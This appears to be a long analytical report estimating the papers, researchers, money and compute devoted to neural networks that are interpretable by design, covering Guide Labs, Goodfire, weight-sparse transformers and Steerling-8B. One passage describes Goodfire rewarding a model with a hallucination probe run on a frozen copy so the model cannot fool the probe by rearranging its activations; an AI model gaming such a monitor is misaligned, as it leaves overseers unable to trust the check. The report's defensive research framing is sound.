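Nauta and colleagues studied how researchers evaluate explanations, and the split between the two routes is a by-product of that work. They searched twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with a title word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and had 494 left after removing workshop papers, tutorials and the like. Of these, they kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 of those introduced a new method.

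For each of the 312, they recorded what type of method it was:

- 50% explained a model after training;
- 49% built interpretability into the model;
- 6% trained a model to output explanations by showing it correct ones.

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could belong to several types. They correspond to roughly 156 post-hoc papers and 153 with built-in interpretability.

This near-even split suggests that academics did not ignore the by-design route. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* calls training for interpretability "a largely unexplored design space", though it also warns that confident claims in this area outpace the evidence. "Largely unexplored" may describe large language models, but it doesn't describe machine learning as a whole, where about 150 papers at twelve conferences had proposed some form of built-in interpretability by the end of 2020.

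Rudin (2018) made an earlier and more careful complaint in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writing that computer vision had a vast and growing literature on explaining deep networks after training, but less work on designing interpretable ones. Rudin proposed studying how people explain a difficult visual classification to each other and building that form of reasoning into the network. The disagreement with Nauta and colleagues' figures may be partly due to timing, since their yearly counts rose sharply only in 2018, but most of it probably comes from differences in what "built-in" means.

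Nauta and colleagues used the term broadly, to cover models that are transparent throughout, attention mechanisms, and constraints such as sparsity that researchers add during training. Jacovi and Goldberg questioned whether attention counts as an explanation. The 49% would include a paper in which researchers added an attention layer to an otherwise opaque network and displayed the attention weights.

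They also sorted the same papers by the problem each addressed. One category, "transparent box design", is much stricter because it requires the model that makes the predictions to be interpretable itself. Only 13% of the papers, or about 41, met it. The difference between the two shares means that at least 36% of the papers built some interpretability into a model without making it transparent. Rudin was right by the strict standard, since post-hoc papers outnumbered by-design papers by almost four to one, but the two were level by the loose standard.

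Both categories can include models other than neural networks, which the narrow definition excludes. Three-quarters of the papers dealt with neural networks, and the rest only with other models, such as sets of decision trees, or with any model at all. Even if every paper in that remaining quarter used built-in interpretability, 49 − 25 = 24% of the sample, or about 75 papers in the loose count, must have built it into a neural network. The strict count has no such minimum, because all 41 transparent models could in principle be decision trees or rule lists, though this is very unlikely given that prototype networks such as ProtoPNet already existed.

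A title search has its own problems. Koh and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* contains none of the three word stems, so the search missed it. It would also miss post-hoc papers with titles about saliency maps or visualising neurons. It's not obvious whether it misses more by-design papers or more post-hoc ones. Of the 494 main papers with a matching title, 133 (27%) were not about explaining a machine-learning model, which is a good reason to distrust any keyword count that nobody has checked by reading the papers.

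### What newer surveys add

Later reviews still distinguish the routes, but they mostly describe methods rather than measure how much work each route has received. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of XAI in computer vision, divides the field into saliency maps, concept bottlenecks, prototype-based methods and hybrids. Two of the four families are by-design, but that reflects the variety of ideas rather than the number of papers, since a family gets one heading whether it has five papers or five hundred.

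*A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* comes closer, since it labels each method for image networks as post-hoc or self-interpretable. It also finds that about 95% of the accompanying code bases are research prototypes and that two-thirds are inconsistent with their papers. A count of papers therefore overstates how many working methods of either kind another team could use.

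The survey by Ji and colleagues gives a minimum for by-design work. Its table of attribution-based networks lists 54 representative studies, ten of which use attention. These networks are only one of the survey's five families, and the survey selects mainly from leading conferences and journals. The worldwide literature on self-interpretable networks, defined fairly generously, must therefore run to well over a hundred papers. Räuker and colleagues' total of more than 300 works can't serve as a minimum because it combines by-design work with methods for interpreting networks after training.

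Ji and colleagues also say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first systematic and comprehensive review of self-interpretable neural networks. General surveys up to 2024 mainly covered post-hoc methods, such as heat maps, and treated networks with built-in explanations briefly. That may help explain why interpretability by design looks more neglected than Nauta and colleagues' count implies.

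Searching for "explainable model" or "interpretable model" would give a larger and more recent figure, but it would not measure work on interpretability by design, because many papers use these terms for models explained with post-hoc methods. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed papers from 2016 to 2022 that apply AI to a practical problem and mention SHAP or LIME, two popular post-hoc tools that score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Of the 281 papers they read in full, 187 applied a post-hoc method and called the model explainable or interpretable. Another 34 used the word "explainable" but applied no explanation method.

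Mainali and Weber chose papers that mention post-hoc tools, so their sample cannot show what share of the literature is post-hoc. It does show that the label "explainable" is almost useless for finding by-design work among applications. A hospital team that runs SHAP on an ordinary network may describe its model in the same words as a team that built a concept bottleneck. Only 35 of the 187 papers evaluated their explanations in any way, so most of them based their claim to an explainable model on having run a post-hoc tool.

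### Many methods, few tests of the result

Research papers are only slightly better on this point. Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the 312 papers that introduced a method offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples where the explanation looks sensible. Studies with human users are more relevant to whether people understand the models, but only 22% of the papers included one. Of those studies, 23% used experts in the relevant field, or about 16 papers in seven years. The share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20% over that period, even as quantitative tests became slightly more common.

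Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers skipped quantitative evaluation, arguing that their architecture was inherently interpretable. The leaky concept bottlenecks show that this claim needs testing. So some of the 153 papers in the built-in category may describe networks that nobody has shown to be more understandable than ordinary ones.

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) make the most recent version of this complaint in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*. They argue that after more than a decade, XAI for computer vision has a mature set of tools, including heat maps, pictures of what a neuron responds to, concept-based methods and circuit analyses. But they say that almost all of the field's effort went into building and comparing those tools, and that researchers rarely asked how interpretable the models themselves are, or whether models are becoming more or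 less interpretable.

Colin and colleagues want two kinds of work instead. The first, which researchers could begin now, is using existing tools to compare what different models represent and compute. The second is measuring whether people can understand a model. They insist on independent evaluators for this, because experts who built or studied the model tend to confirm what they already expect. Even Anthropic's blinded test of SoLU would not meet this requirement, because its evaluators were coauthors.

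To make networks more interpretable by design, researchers need a way to tell whether a new design is better than the last. If Colin and colleagues are right that little work compares models, a few hundred by-design papers may be a few hundred separate proposals, with much less cumulative progress than a reader might infer from the count. Nauta and colleagues thought the most promising next step for XAI was to build measures of explanation quality into training, which would turn evaluation research into by-design research. But that also requires measures that track human understanding.

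### An estimate

The estimate covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. It combines the by-design papers among the 657 safety papers on interpretability with those among XAI papers that the classification put elsewhere.

The size of the second group has to be estimated from Nauta and colleagues' older count of 119 XAI papers at these conferences over seven years. If between half and all of them appeared in 2019 and 2020, when the conferences accepted 6,370 papers, XAI made up between 0.9% and 1.9% of accepted papers in those two years. Very few of those XAI papers can have been in the safety class, which was still tiny, so the same percentages are a guess at XAI's share outside safety in later years. Applied to all 55,794 papers, they give roughly 500 to 1,000 XAI papers.

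The next step is to estimate the share of those papers that are about interpretability by design. The low case uses 13%, the share of transparent models in Nauta and colleagues' sample, and the high case uses 49%, the share with any built-in interpretability. The middle case uses 25%, close to the lower bound for built-in interpretability in neural networks. The right share is below 49% because that figure includes attention layers. It is probably above 13% because that figure leaves out partly transparent designs, such as a bottleneck on top of an opaque image network.

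The share for the 657 safety papers hasn't been measured, but it is probably small because the catalogue focuses heavily on models that are already trained. The calculation uses assumed shares of 2%, 5% and 10%. In the low case, 13% of 500 (65) plus 2% of 657 (13) gives 78 papers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| XAI papers outside the safety class | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| By-design share of those papers | 13% | 25% | 49% |
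| By-design share of the 657 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| By-design papers in total | 78 | 220 | 556 |
| As a share of all accepted papers | 0.14% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| As a share of interpretability and XAI papers | 7% | 16% | 34% |

About 1,100 to 1,200 papers are post-hoc in all three cases, so they outnumber by-design papers by about two to one in the high case and almost fourteen to one in the low case. The guessed share of the 657 has fairly little effect, since raising it from 2% to 10% adds only about 50 papers.

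The weakest assumption is that, outside the safety class, XAI's share of accepted papers and its mix of methods have not changed since 2020. Nearly 90% of the papers in the calculation date from 2021 or later, after Nauta and colleagues' sample ends. If XAI's share of accepted papers doubled after 2020, the middle estimate would rise from 220 to about 390. If the by-design share of XAI instead fell from 25% to 10%, as researchers turned to language models that others had already trained, the estimate would drop to about 120. Both changes seem plausible, and they could have happened together.

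These three conferences supplied only about a third of the 361 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review. The rest came from nine others, including meetings on computer vision, language and data mining. If that proportion still holds, tripling the XAI part of the estimate gives about 200 to 1,500 by-design papers across the twelve conferences, with a middle value near 600. This leaves out journals, smaller conferences and company research. The plausible academic total is therefore in the hundreds, and perhaps above a thousand. With that many papers, someone has probably already thought of a simple idea for making small image classifiers readable. The total is much weaker evidence that someone has thought of a simple idea for large language models, because most of those papers will have dealt with other kinds of network.

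Someone could improve the estimate considerably with a modest amount of work, by reading 200 papers drawn at random from those the 2026 classification placed with XAI and recording which ones used an architecture or training objective chosen to make a network understandable. If a quarter of them did, the statistical margin would be about six percentage points either way, compared with the present range of 13% to 49%. A second reader would need to label the same papers independently, because the present range comes mainly from disagreement about which papers should count.

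## How many researchers and how much money does it have?

The equivalent of 10 to 40 full-time researchers worldwide probably work on language models that are interpretable by design. For neural networks of every kind, the academic effort has averaged the equivalent of around 75 full-time researchers since 2019, with a very wide margin of error. Guide Labs, which works almost entirely on interpretable-by-design models, has raised about $9 million. Goodfire, which mostly uses interpretability for other purposes, has raised more than $200 million.

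Most of these figures involve some arithmetic and a few guesses. The unit for people is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time. A professor who spends one day a week on concept bottlenecks counts as 0.2 FTE.

### From papers to people

The paper count gave 200 to 1,500 by-design papers at twelve academic conferences from 2019 to 2026, with a middle value near 600. The calculation below uses a guess of 0.5 to 1.5 person-years of work per paper. A typical project might occupy a doctoral student for most of a year, with a few weeks or months of help from supervisors and co-authors.

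| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-design papers, 2019–2026 | 200 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Person-years per paper | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Person-years in total | 100 | 600 | 2,250 |
| Average FTEs over eight years | 13 | 75 | 281 |

The average doesn't show how much the effort grew. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted more than four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If by-design work kept a constant share of them, as assumed in the paper estimate, 2025 alone accounts for about 22% of the by-design papers, which puts the middle estimate for that year at about 130 FTEs.

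Most of those 600 papers will have dealt with image classifiers and tabular data, so language models need a separate count. Apart from Guide Labs' model, ten of the projects described earlier tried to make language models more readable between 2023 and 2025: Backpack, codebook features, CB-LLM, MONET, MxD, MoE-X, Apollo-MoE, CoCoMix, B-cos language models and the transformers with sparse weights. If each project had five authors who each spent a third of a year on it, the ten took about 17 person-years, or an average of roughly 6 FTEs over the three years.

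There must be other projects, and an estimate for a different kind of research gives a rough idea of how many people a short list of papers misses. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 FTEs work on "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple post-hoc tools such as probes to concrete safety problems. Its entry on this research lists three publications with 47 different authors. If each author spent a third of a year on the work, they would amount to about 16 FTEs, roughly a quarter to half of the estimate.

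Multiplying the 6 FTEs by the same factor gives 12 to 24, and Guide Labs adds 4 to 9, for a total of about 16 to 33 FTEs. Since a third of a year per author is a guess, 10 to 40 better reflects the uncertainty.

The correction shouldn't carry much weight. The catalogue entry doesn't show how it reached its figure of 30 to 60, and the people it names in connection with the agenda include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who both probably spend little time working on probes.

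### From the whole safety field down

The second approach starts with everyone who works on AI safety and narrows the count from there. In September 2025, nearly 70 active organisations were known to work on technical AI safety. They had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff between them, up from about 300 in 2022.

Those staff numbers are estimates based largely on the organisations' websites. They cover people who work at safety organisations, so they leave out a university researcher who studies robustness but doesn't use the word "safety", and may include an administrator at a safety institute. The total also omits many Chinese groups. It includes 10 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though one of the center's members puts the number of technical staff at about 18.

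The definition of safety matters even more. Large AI companies might have more than 500 FTEs adjusting language models to follow instructions and behave well. Whether this work is safety research or ordinary product development is a matter of opinion, and including all of these people could almost double the size of the field.

Ten of the organisations specialise in interpretability and have 122 FTEs in total. The largest are Anthropic's group with 40, Goodfire with 29, Transluce with 15 and David Bau's academic group with 12. Guide Labs, with 4, is the only one whose whole programme clearly fits the narrow definition. Its staff make up about 3% of the interpretability staff and well under 1% of technical safety staff.

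The figure of 122 is too low as a count of interpretability researchers. Each organisation is listed under a single subject, so interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind are counted under a general entry. The figure also predates Goodfire's largest funding round. A range of 120 to 250 allows for these gaps and some growth.

If the share of safety researchers on interpretability who build readable networks matches the 2% to 10% assumed in the estimate of papers, they amount to 2 to 25 FTEs. The number can't be as low as 2, since Guide Labs alone had 4, but the top of the range overlaps with the estimate built up from projects. Both approaches are consistent with 10 to 25 people, and about 20 is a reasonable single guess for language models.

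If the estimate of 20 is roughly right, one professor could expand the worldwide by-design effort on language models by about 15% by taking on three doctoral students in this area. In that case, Anthropic's interpretability group alone had about twice as many people in 2025 as that entire effort.

### Guide Labs

Julius Adebayo, who had spent years showing how post-hoc explanations fail, co-founded Guide Labs in 2023. Counts of its staff range from 4 FTEs in the 2025 figures to 7 employees on the recruitment site Built In (*Guide Labs*) and 9 team members on the start-up investor Y Combinator's site (*Guide Labs*). The counts may differ only because the pages were updated at different times.

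Guide Labs says it closed a $9.3 million seed round led by the venture firm Initialized Capital. Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs* reported a $9 million round in December 2025 and named the same six investment firms, so this is almost certainly the same round. At an assumed cost of $500,000 per person per year, $9.3 million would pay nine people for about two years, excluding computing costs.

The company's staff is small, but it has tried the idea seriously and produced quite a lot. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) reports in a later update that the company built an automatic system for labelling training text with concepts, and released the language model and 10 billion tokens labelled with 16,790 concepts.

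The academic and company counts also overlap. Guide Labs' team had published more than two dozen papers at leading machine-learning venues, some of which may already be counted among the by-design papers. Someone who finished a doctorate on interpretable models and then joined the company is counted in both totals, though in different years.

### What Goodfire means by intentional design

Goodfire's plans for training involve a different use of interpretability. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, starts with the complaint that developers have very little control over what a model learns from a training example. If someone trains a language model on correct solutions to maths problems, all written in pirate speech, the model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Ordinary training offers no way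 to teach it the maths without the pirate speech.

Goodfire calls choosing between them "intentional design". The process begins with a normal training step, in which the training program computes the gradient, a long list of numbers that measure how the error on the pirate text would change if each of the model's activations changed slightly.

Goodfire then breaks the gradient into parts that have names. A sparse autoencoder has already supplied a set of features, each with a direction among the activations and a short automatically written description. For each feature j, the researchers compute

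score of feature j = average over words t of aⱼ(t) × (dⱼ · g(t))

Here aⱼ(t) is how active the feature is at word t, dⱼ is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient at that word. The product dⱼ · g(t) measures how much the error would change if the feature became slightly stronger.

Suppose the pirate feature has an activation of 3 at some word, and the error changes at a rate of −0.5 as the feature strengthens. Its score there is 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. An arithmetic feature with an activation of 2 and a rate of −0.3 scores −0.6, so training on this word would push the model more towards pirate speech than towards arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the update also affected features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", neither of which has much to do with maths.

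Next, someone chooses what the model should learn. A user could write "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", and the system would match the request to the feature descriptions. McGrath also imagines a second language model that inspects every training example and decides which lessons to keep, using a written set of principles.

The last step is changing the update. McGrath says the obvious method, deleting the part of the gradient that points in the pirate direction, eventually fails because training on the text still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't set them out. It describes their common principle as not fighting the training process, and says the current ones can handle only fairly simple behaviours.

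In a more concrete example, Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact. It then used the probe's readings as a reward during training, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. As a result, the model in training can't earn a better reward just by rearranging its activations to fool the probe, and has to write different text. According to Goodfire, the method halved the number of hallucinations, and the probe still worked on the trained model.

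That last finding is encouraging, but it only shows that the model stayed about as readable in one respect. Training did not reward the model for making its features easier to understand. Intentional design uses readable features to change what the model learns, so it belongs in the middle circle.

McGrath says the method depends on first being able to interpret the model. He expects most of the early benefit in post-training, after the model's internal structure has largely formed. He also notes that the meaning of a model's components can drift as training continues, so a description that was accurate at the start may become wrong. Guide Labs tries to avoid this problem by building concepts into the model.

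### Why Goodfire's $207 million can't go in the narrow total

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds, about 22 times Guide Labs' seed money. It raised a $7 million seed round, announced in August 2024 (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*); a $50 million Series A, announced in April 2025 (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*); and $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, announced in February 2026 (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

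Most of that sum probably funds work other than training networks. The February announcement describes two main uses for Goodfire's platform. The first is intentional design, which includes training but also debugging models and monitoring them after release. Goodfire describes training as only "one part" of intentional design, and it was just beginning to invest more in that part. The second use is scientific discovery, in which researchers look inside models trained on scientific data to find out what the models have learned. Goodfire's main example is a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. The company also pays for basic research.

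Later events fit the same pattern. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire that people can now understand most of the neurons in existing language models. Whether or not he is right, the people who did that research spent months studying finished models, not designing new architectures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Goodfire agreed in November 2026 to send researchers to OpenAI to analyse its models during training runs. That work belongs in the middle circle only if the researchers use what they see to change the run.

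In its February announcement, however, Goodfire invited a few organisations to become partners in building "custom, interpretable, frontier models". If the company builds such models, some of its money would belong in the narrow total, but it hasn't said how much it plans to spend on them.

If a fifth of the $207 million eventually pays for interpretability-guided training, the middle circle would get about $41 million, more than four times what Guide Labs has raised in total. A fifth is a guess, and the real share could easily be a twentieth or a half. But the middle circle could plausibly be getting several times as much private money as the narrow one.

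A company's valuation is even less useful as a measure of effort. Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation is what investors thought the whole company was worth, and it never received most of that sum. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over four times as much. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese-language summary of that report, says the two companies never reached a deal. The price that someone might pay for Goodfire had quadrupled within months without funding any additional research.

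According to the same summary, Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, about 2% of that year's $50 million round.

### Grants for academics

Public agencies and charities pay for much of the academic work, usually through grants that cover several kinds of research. For example, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. It pursued three strategies: getting deep networks to produce explanations, building interpretable models, and inferring a readable model from the behaviour of an opaque one. Only the second counts as interpretability by design, and it included models other than neural networks. The programme's total budget would greatly overstate the money spent on training neural networks to be interpretable by design.

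Philanthropic money raises a similar problem. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. It starred its favourite topics, such as preventing "jailbreaks", in which a user gets a model to ignore its restrictions. It marked others with a dagger to warn that proposals on them would face a high bar, and encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid those topics and preferably choose a starred one.

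These marks probably influence what researchers propose, but they don't show how much money each area received. A funder might list a topic and get no good applications, or fund a by-design project under another heading. Calculating a proper total would require reading the description of each award and deciding whether it fits.

Another way to estimate academic spending is from the cost of the researchers. The earlier calculation gave a middle value of 600 person-years from 2019 to 2026. Most of the researchers would have been doctoral students and postdocs. If each costs a university $150,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, the total is $90 million. The low estimate of 100 person-years at $100,000 each gives $10 million, and the high estimate of 2,250 person-years at $200,000 each gives $450 million.

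This method includes grants without anyone having to find them all. Adding DARPA's or a charity's payments on top would count some of the same salaries twice. But the result depends on every assumption in the paper count, plus two more about time and cost.

Even so, the $90 million figure is useful for comparison. It covers eight years of academic work on image classifiers, models for tabular data and language models, yet it is less than two thirds of what Goodfire raised in its February 2026 round. If a tenth of it went to work on language models, that work received about $9 million, roughly what Guide Labs raised from investors.

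### Compared with work on capabilities

Capabilities research is far larger, though no exact ratio is available. The biggest AI companies each employ thousands of people, but many work in sales, operations or safety, and engineers who improve a product may or may not count as researchers. A deliberately low guess is that five frontier laboratories each have 400 people whose main job is making models perform better. That gives 2,000 people, compared with about 20 working on language models that are interpretable by design, or a ratio of about 100 to 1. If that smaller group has between 10 and 40 people, the ratio is between 50 and 200 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher, because the 2,000 excludes universities, smaller companies and all other laboratories.

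For comparison, the start-up Ricursive Intelligence (2026) uses AI to design computer chips, which it hopes will speed up AI. Less than two months after launching, it announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. That round is 32 times Guide Labs' seed funding, and more than Goodfire and Guide Labs have ever raised combined.

Chip design is only one branch of capabilities work, and it is unusually expensive. The company plans to spend the money on computing equipment as well as staff. Many companies struggle to raise anything, so it would be unfair to treat one successful funding round as typical.

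Large technology companies' spending on data centres is a poor measure of their research spending, though including it would make the contrast look much larger. The processors in a data centre may run for years, and many are used to answer customers' questions rather than to train new models. The same data centre can also run interpretability experiments. Comparing research budgets would require counting only the processor time used for experiments and training runs, then adding the salaries of the people who designed them.

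The table collects the estimates. "Firm" means that a figure comes directly from the organisation it describes or is a sum of such figures. It does not indicate whether the organisation spent the money on research.

| What the figure counts | Estimate | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Academic by-design work on all networks, average for 2019–2026 | 75 FTEs (13–281) | Weak; depends on estimated papers and a guessed amount of work per paper |
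| By-design work on language models, around 2025 | 20 FTEs (10–40) | Weak, although two methods roughly agree |
| Staff of Guide Labs | 4–9 people | Fairly firm; sources differ by date |
| All interpretability staff at safety organisations | 120–250 FTEs | Moderate at the low end; the high end is a guess |
| All technical AI safety staff, 2025 | About 620 FTEs | Moderate; probably too low |
| Capabilities researchers at five laboratories | At least 2,000 people | Assumption, chosen to be low |
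| Money raised by Guide Labs | $9.3 million | Firm |
| Money raised by Goodfire, for all purposes | $207 million | Firm |
| Cost of academic by-design work, 2019–2026 | $90 million ($10–450 million) | Very weak |

A small effort could improve the second row more than any other. Few enough people are involved that someone could take every paper on readable language models from the past two years, write to its main authors, and ask how much of their time they spent on it. A few dozen replies would probably give a better estimate than the multiplication above.

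## How much computing power has it received?

Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B had the largest well-documented training run of any model designed to be interpretable, at about 7.6 × 10²² FLOP. All known attempts to build interpretable language models probably used between 1 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the highest published estimate for a single frontier model and more than a thousand times that total.

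### Six operations per parameter per token

Developers often publish a model's size and the amount of text they trained it on, but not the computing power. A simple rule, which Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, use for Guide Labs' models, converts one into the other:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mostly weights), and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by an activation and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Sending the error signal backward takes about four more, two to compute how the error depends on the activations and two to compute how it depends on the weights.

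OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. This took roughly 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. It leaves out the modest amount of computation that attention uses to compare word positions with each other. It also covers only a single successful run, not failed runs or small experiments.

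### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to everything in the layer's input and output, so anyone tracing a behaviour soon has thousands of connections to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers that lack nearly all of these connections. (This is Leo Gao's team at OpenAI, not the Gao of the language-model survey.)

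Training starts with all the weights in use and has the standard objective of predicting the next token, here in Python code. After every step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of the run, until only about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. The program also zeroes about three quarters of the activations. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, which favors keeping each concept in one place.

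The next step is to find the circuit, the part of the model that produces a particular behaviour. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tests with two possible answers, such as whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each test, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes, and switching it off freezes it at its average activation. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

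task error + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how much a small circuit is worth. The smallest set of nodes that reaches a fixed target error is the circuit.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit left the model able to do the task, while removing only the circuit badly damaged its performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head finds where the first neuron fired and copies the second neuron's value from there.

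Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a "bracket" signal over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is fairly strong evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism, because a merely plausible explanation would probably not have led them to predict such an odd failure.

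The researchers worked through only three circuits by hand, though, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without a specific task to start from. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence from circuits to single weights, reporting that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an interpretable role of their own, far more than in dense models.

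Gao and colleagues found that, with the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of non-zero weights constant improved both. But they could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and even small modern language models have billions.

### A hundred to a thousand times less efficient

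Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second that way, but only about 60 trillion when it handles numbers individually. It is therefore usually quicker to multiply by all of a sparse model's zeros than to skip them.

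The 1,000-fold figure partly reflects the team's decision not to use faster code, which would have made experiments harder to change. One team member has since called the range quite pessimistic, because they hadn't tried very hard to make the implementation efficient and had focused on getting the method to work at all. He still thought it unlikely that the method would ever match the efficiency of ordinary training. The paper gives a physical reason for this: a chip that sends each non-zero weight to its own destination needs extra wiring, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

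The compute of one run has to be estimated. Most of the experiments used 8 layers with a width of 2,048. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the model has 8 × 12 × 2,048² ≈ 400 million, including the zeros. The training data contained 35 billion tokens. One pass through it would take

6 × 4 × 10⁸ × 3.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This calculation includes the weights that are zero because the chips multiplied them during training. Counting only the non-zero weights of the sparsest models would give a figure 1,000 times smaller, which would describe the finished models but not the computation used to train them.

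The team trained many such models because it tried several learning rates for every experiment. If all the runs added up to 100 full passes, the project used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 100 is a guess, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Finding the circuits may have used more computing power than training. The researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to find good settings, or 5,120 jobs per model for 20 tasks. Each step of a job processed up to 32,768 tokens. At an assumed 1,000 steps per job, the total is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or five times as much as the training run. Even a network built to be readable can need a lot of analysis after training, which a comparison of training compute alone would leave out.

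Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators that converted activations between the two at each layer. Changing the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other type of quotation mark. Gao and colleagues describe these results, which come from four-layer models, as preliminary.

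### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs left the transformer itself largely unconstrained and put the readable part at the end. In an ordinary language model, the transformer produces a list of numbers h for each position, and a final layer turns h into a score for every possible token. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept module that sits between the two and rewrites h as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 named concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The last part, ε, is the remainder. Since the final layer is linear, the score for a word such as "plaintiff" is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from ε.

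The company's automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with the named concepts, passage by passage. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × concept error + λ₂ × reconstruction error + λ₃ × overlap

Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right, so the prediction error measures how well it fills in words masked during training. The concept error measures how far the module's guesses are from the labels. Each label covers a whole passage, so the module first combines its guesses pₜ for the individual tokens into 1 − ∏(1 − pₜ), the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.75.

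The reconstruction term trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and the overlap term penalises linear correlation between the two groups. To discourage leakage, the training program at first feeds the true labels into the final layer, then gradually replaces them with the module's predictions.

By the simple rule, training 8 billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens takes 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Madsen and colleagues give 7.6 × 10²², using a formula that also counts attention and the concept module. The hardware use they report is consistent with this. They used 320 A100 chips for about 21 days to process the first 1.2 trillion tokens. At full speed, about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the chips could have done 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, so they ran at a little under 40% of their maximum, which is normal. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this part of the training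 cost about $320,000, a small fraction of the company's seed round.

### Is the interpretability cost small and constant?

In their 2025 post, Ismail and colleagues compared models with and without a concept module at three sizes. The learning curves almost overlapped, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax". Madsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly, with two types of language model, one that writes from left to right and one based on diffusion. They trained each type with and without the module at four compute budgets, spanning three orders of magnitude overall. At each budget they tried four to six model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss (prediction error). They then fitted

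lowest loss ∝ C^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Adding the module changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 in the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 in the diffusion models.

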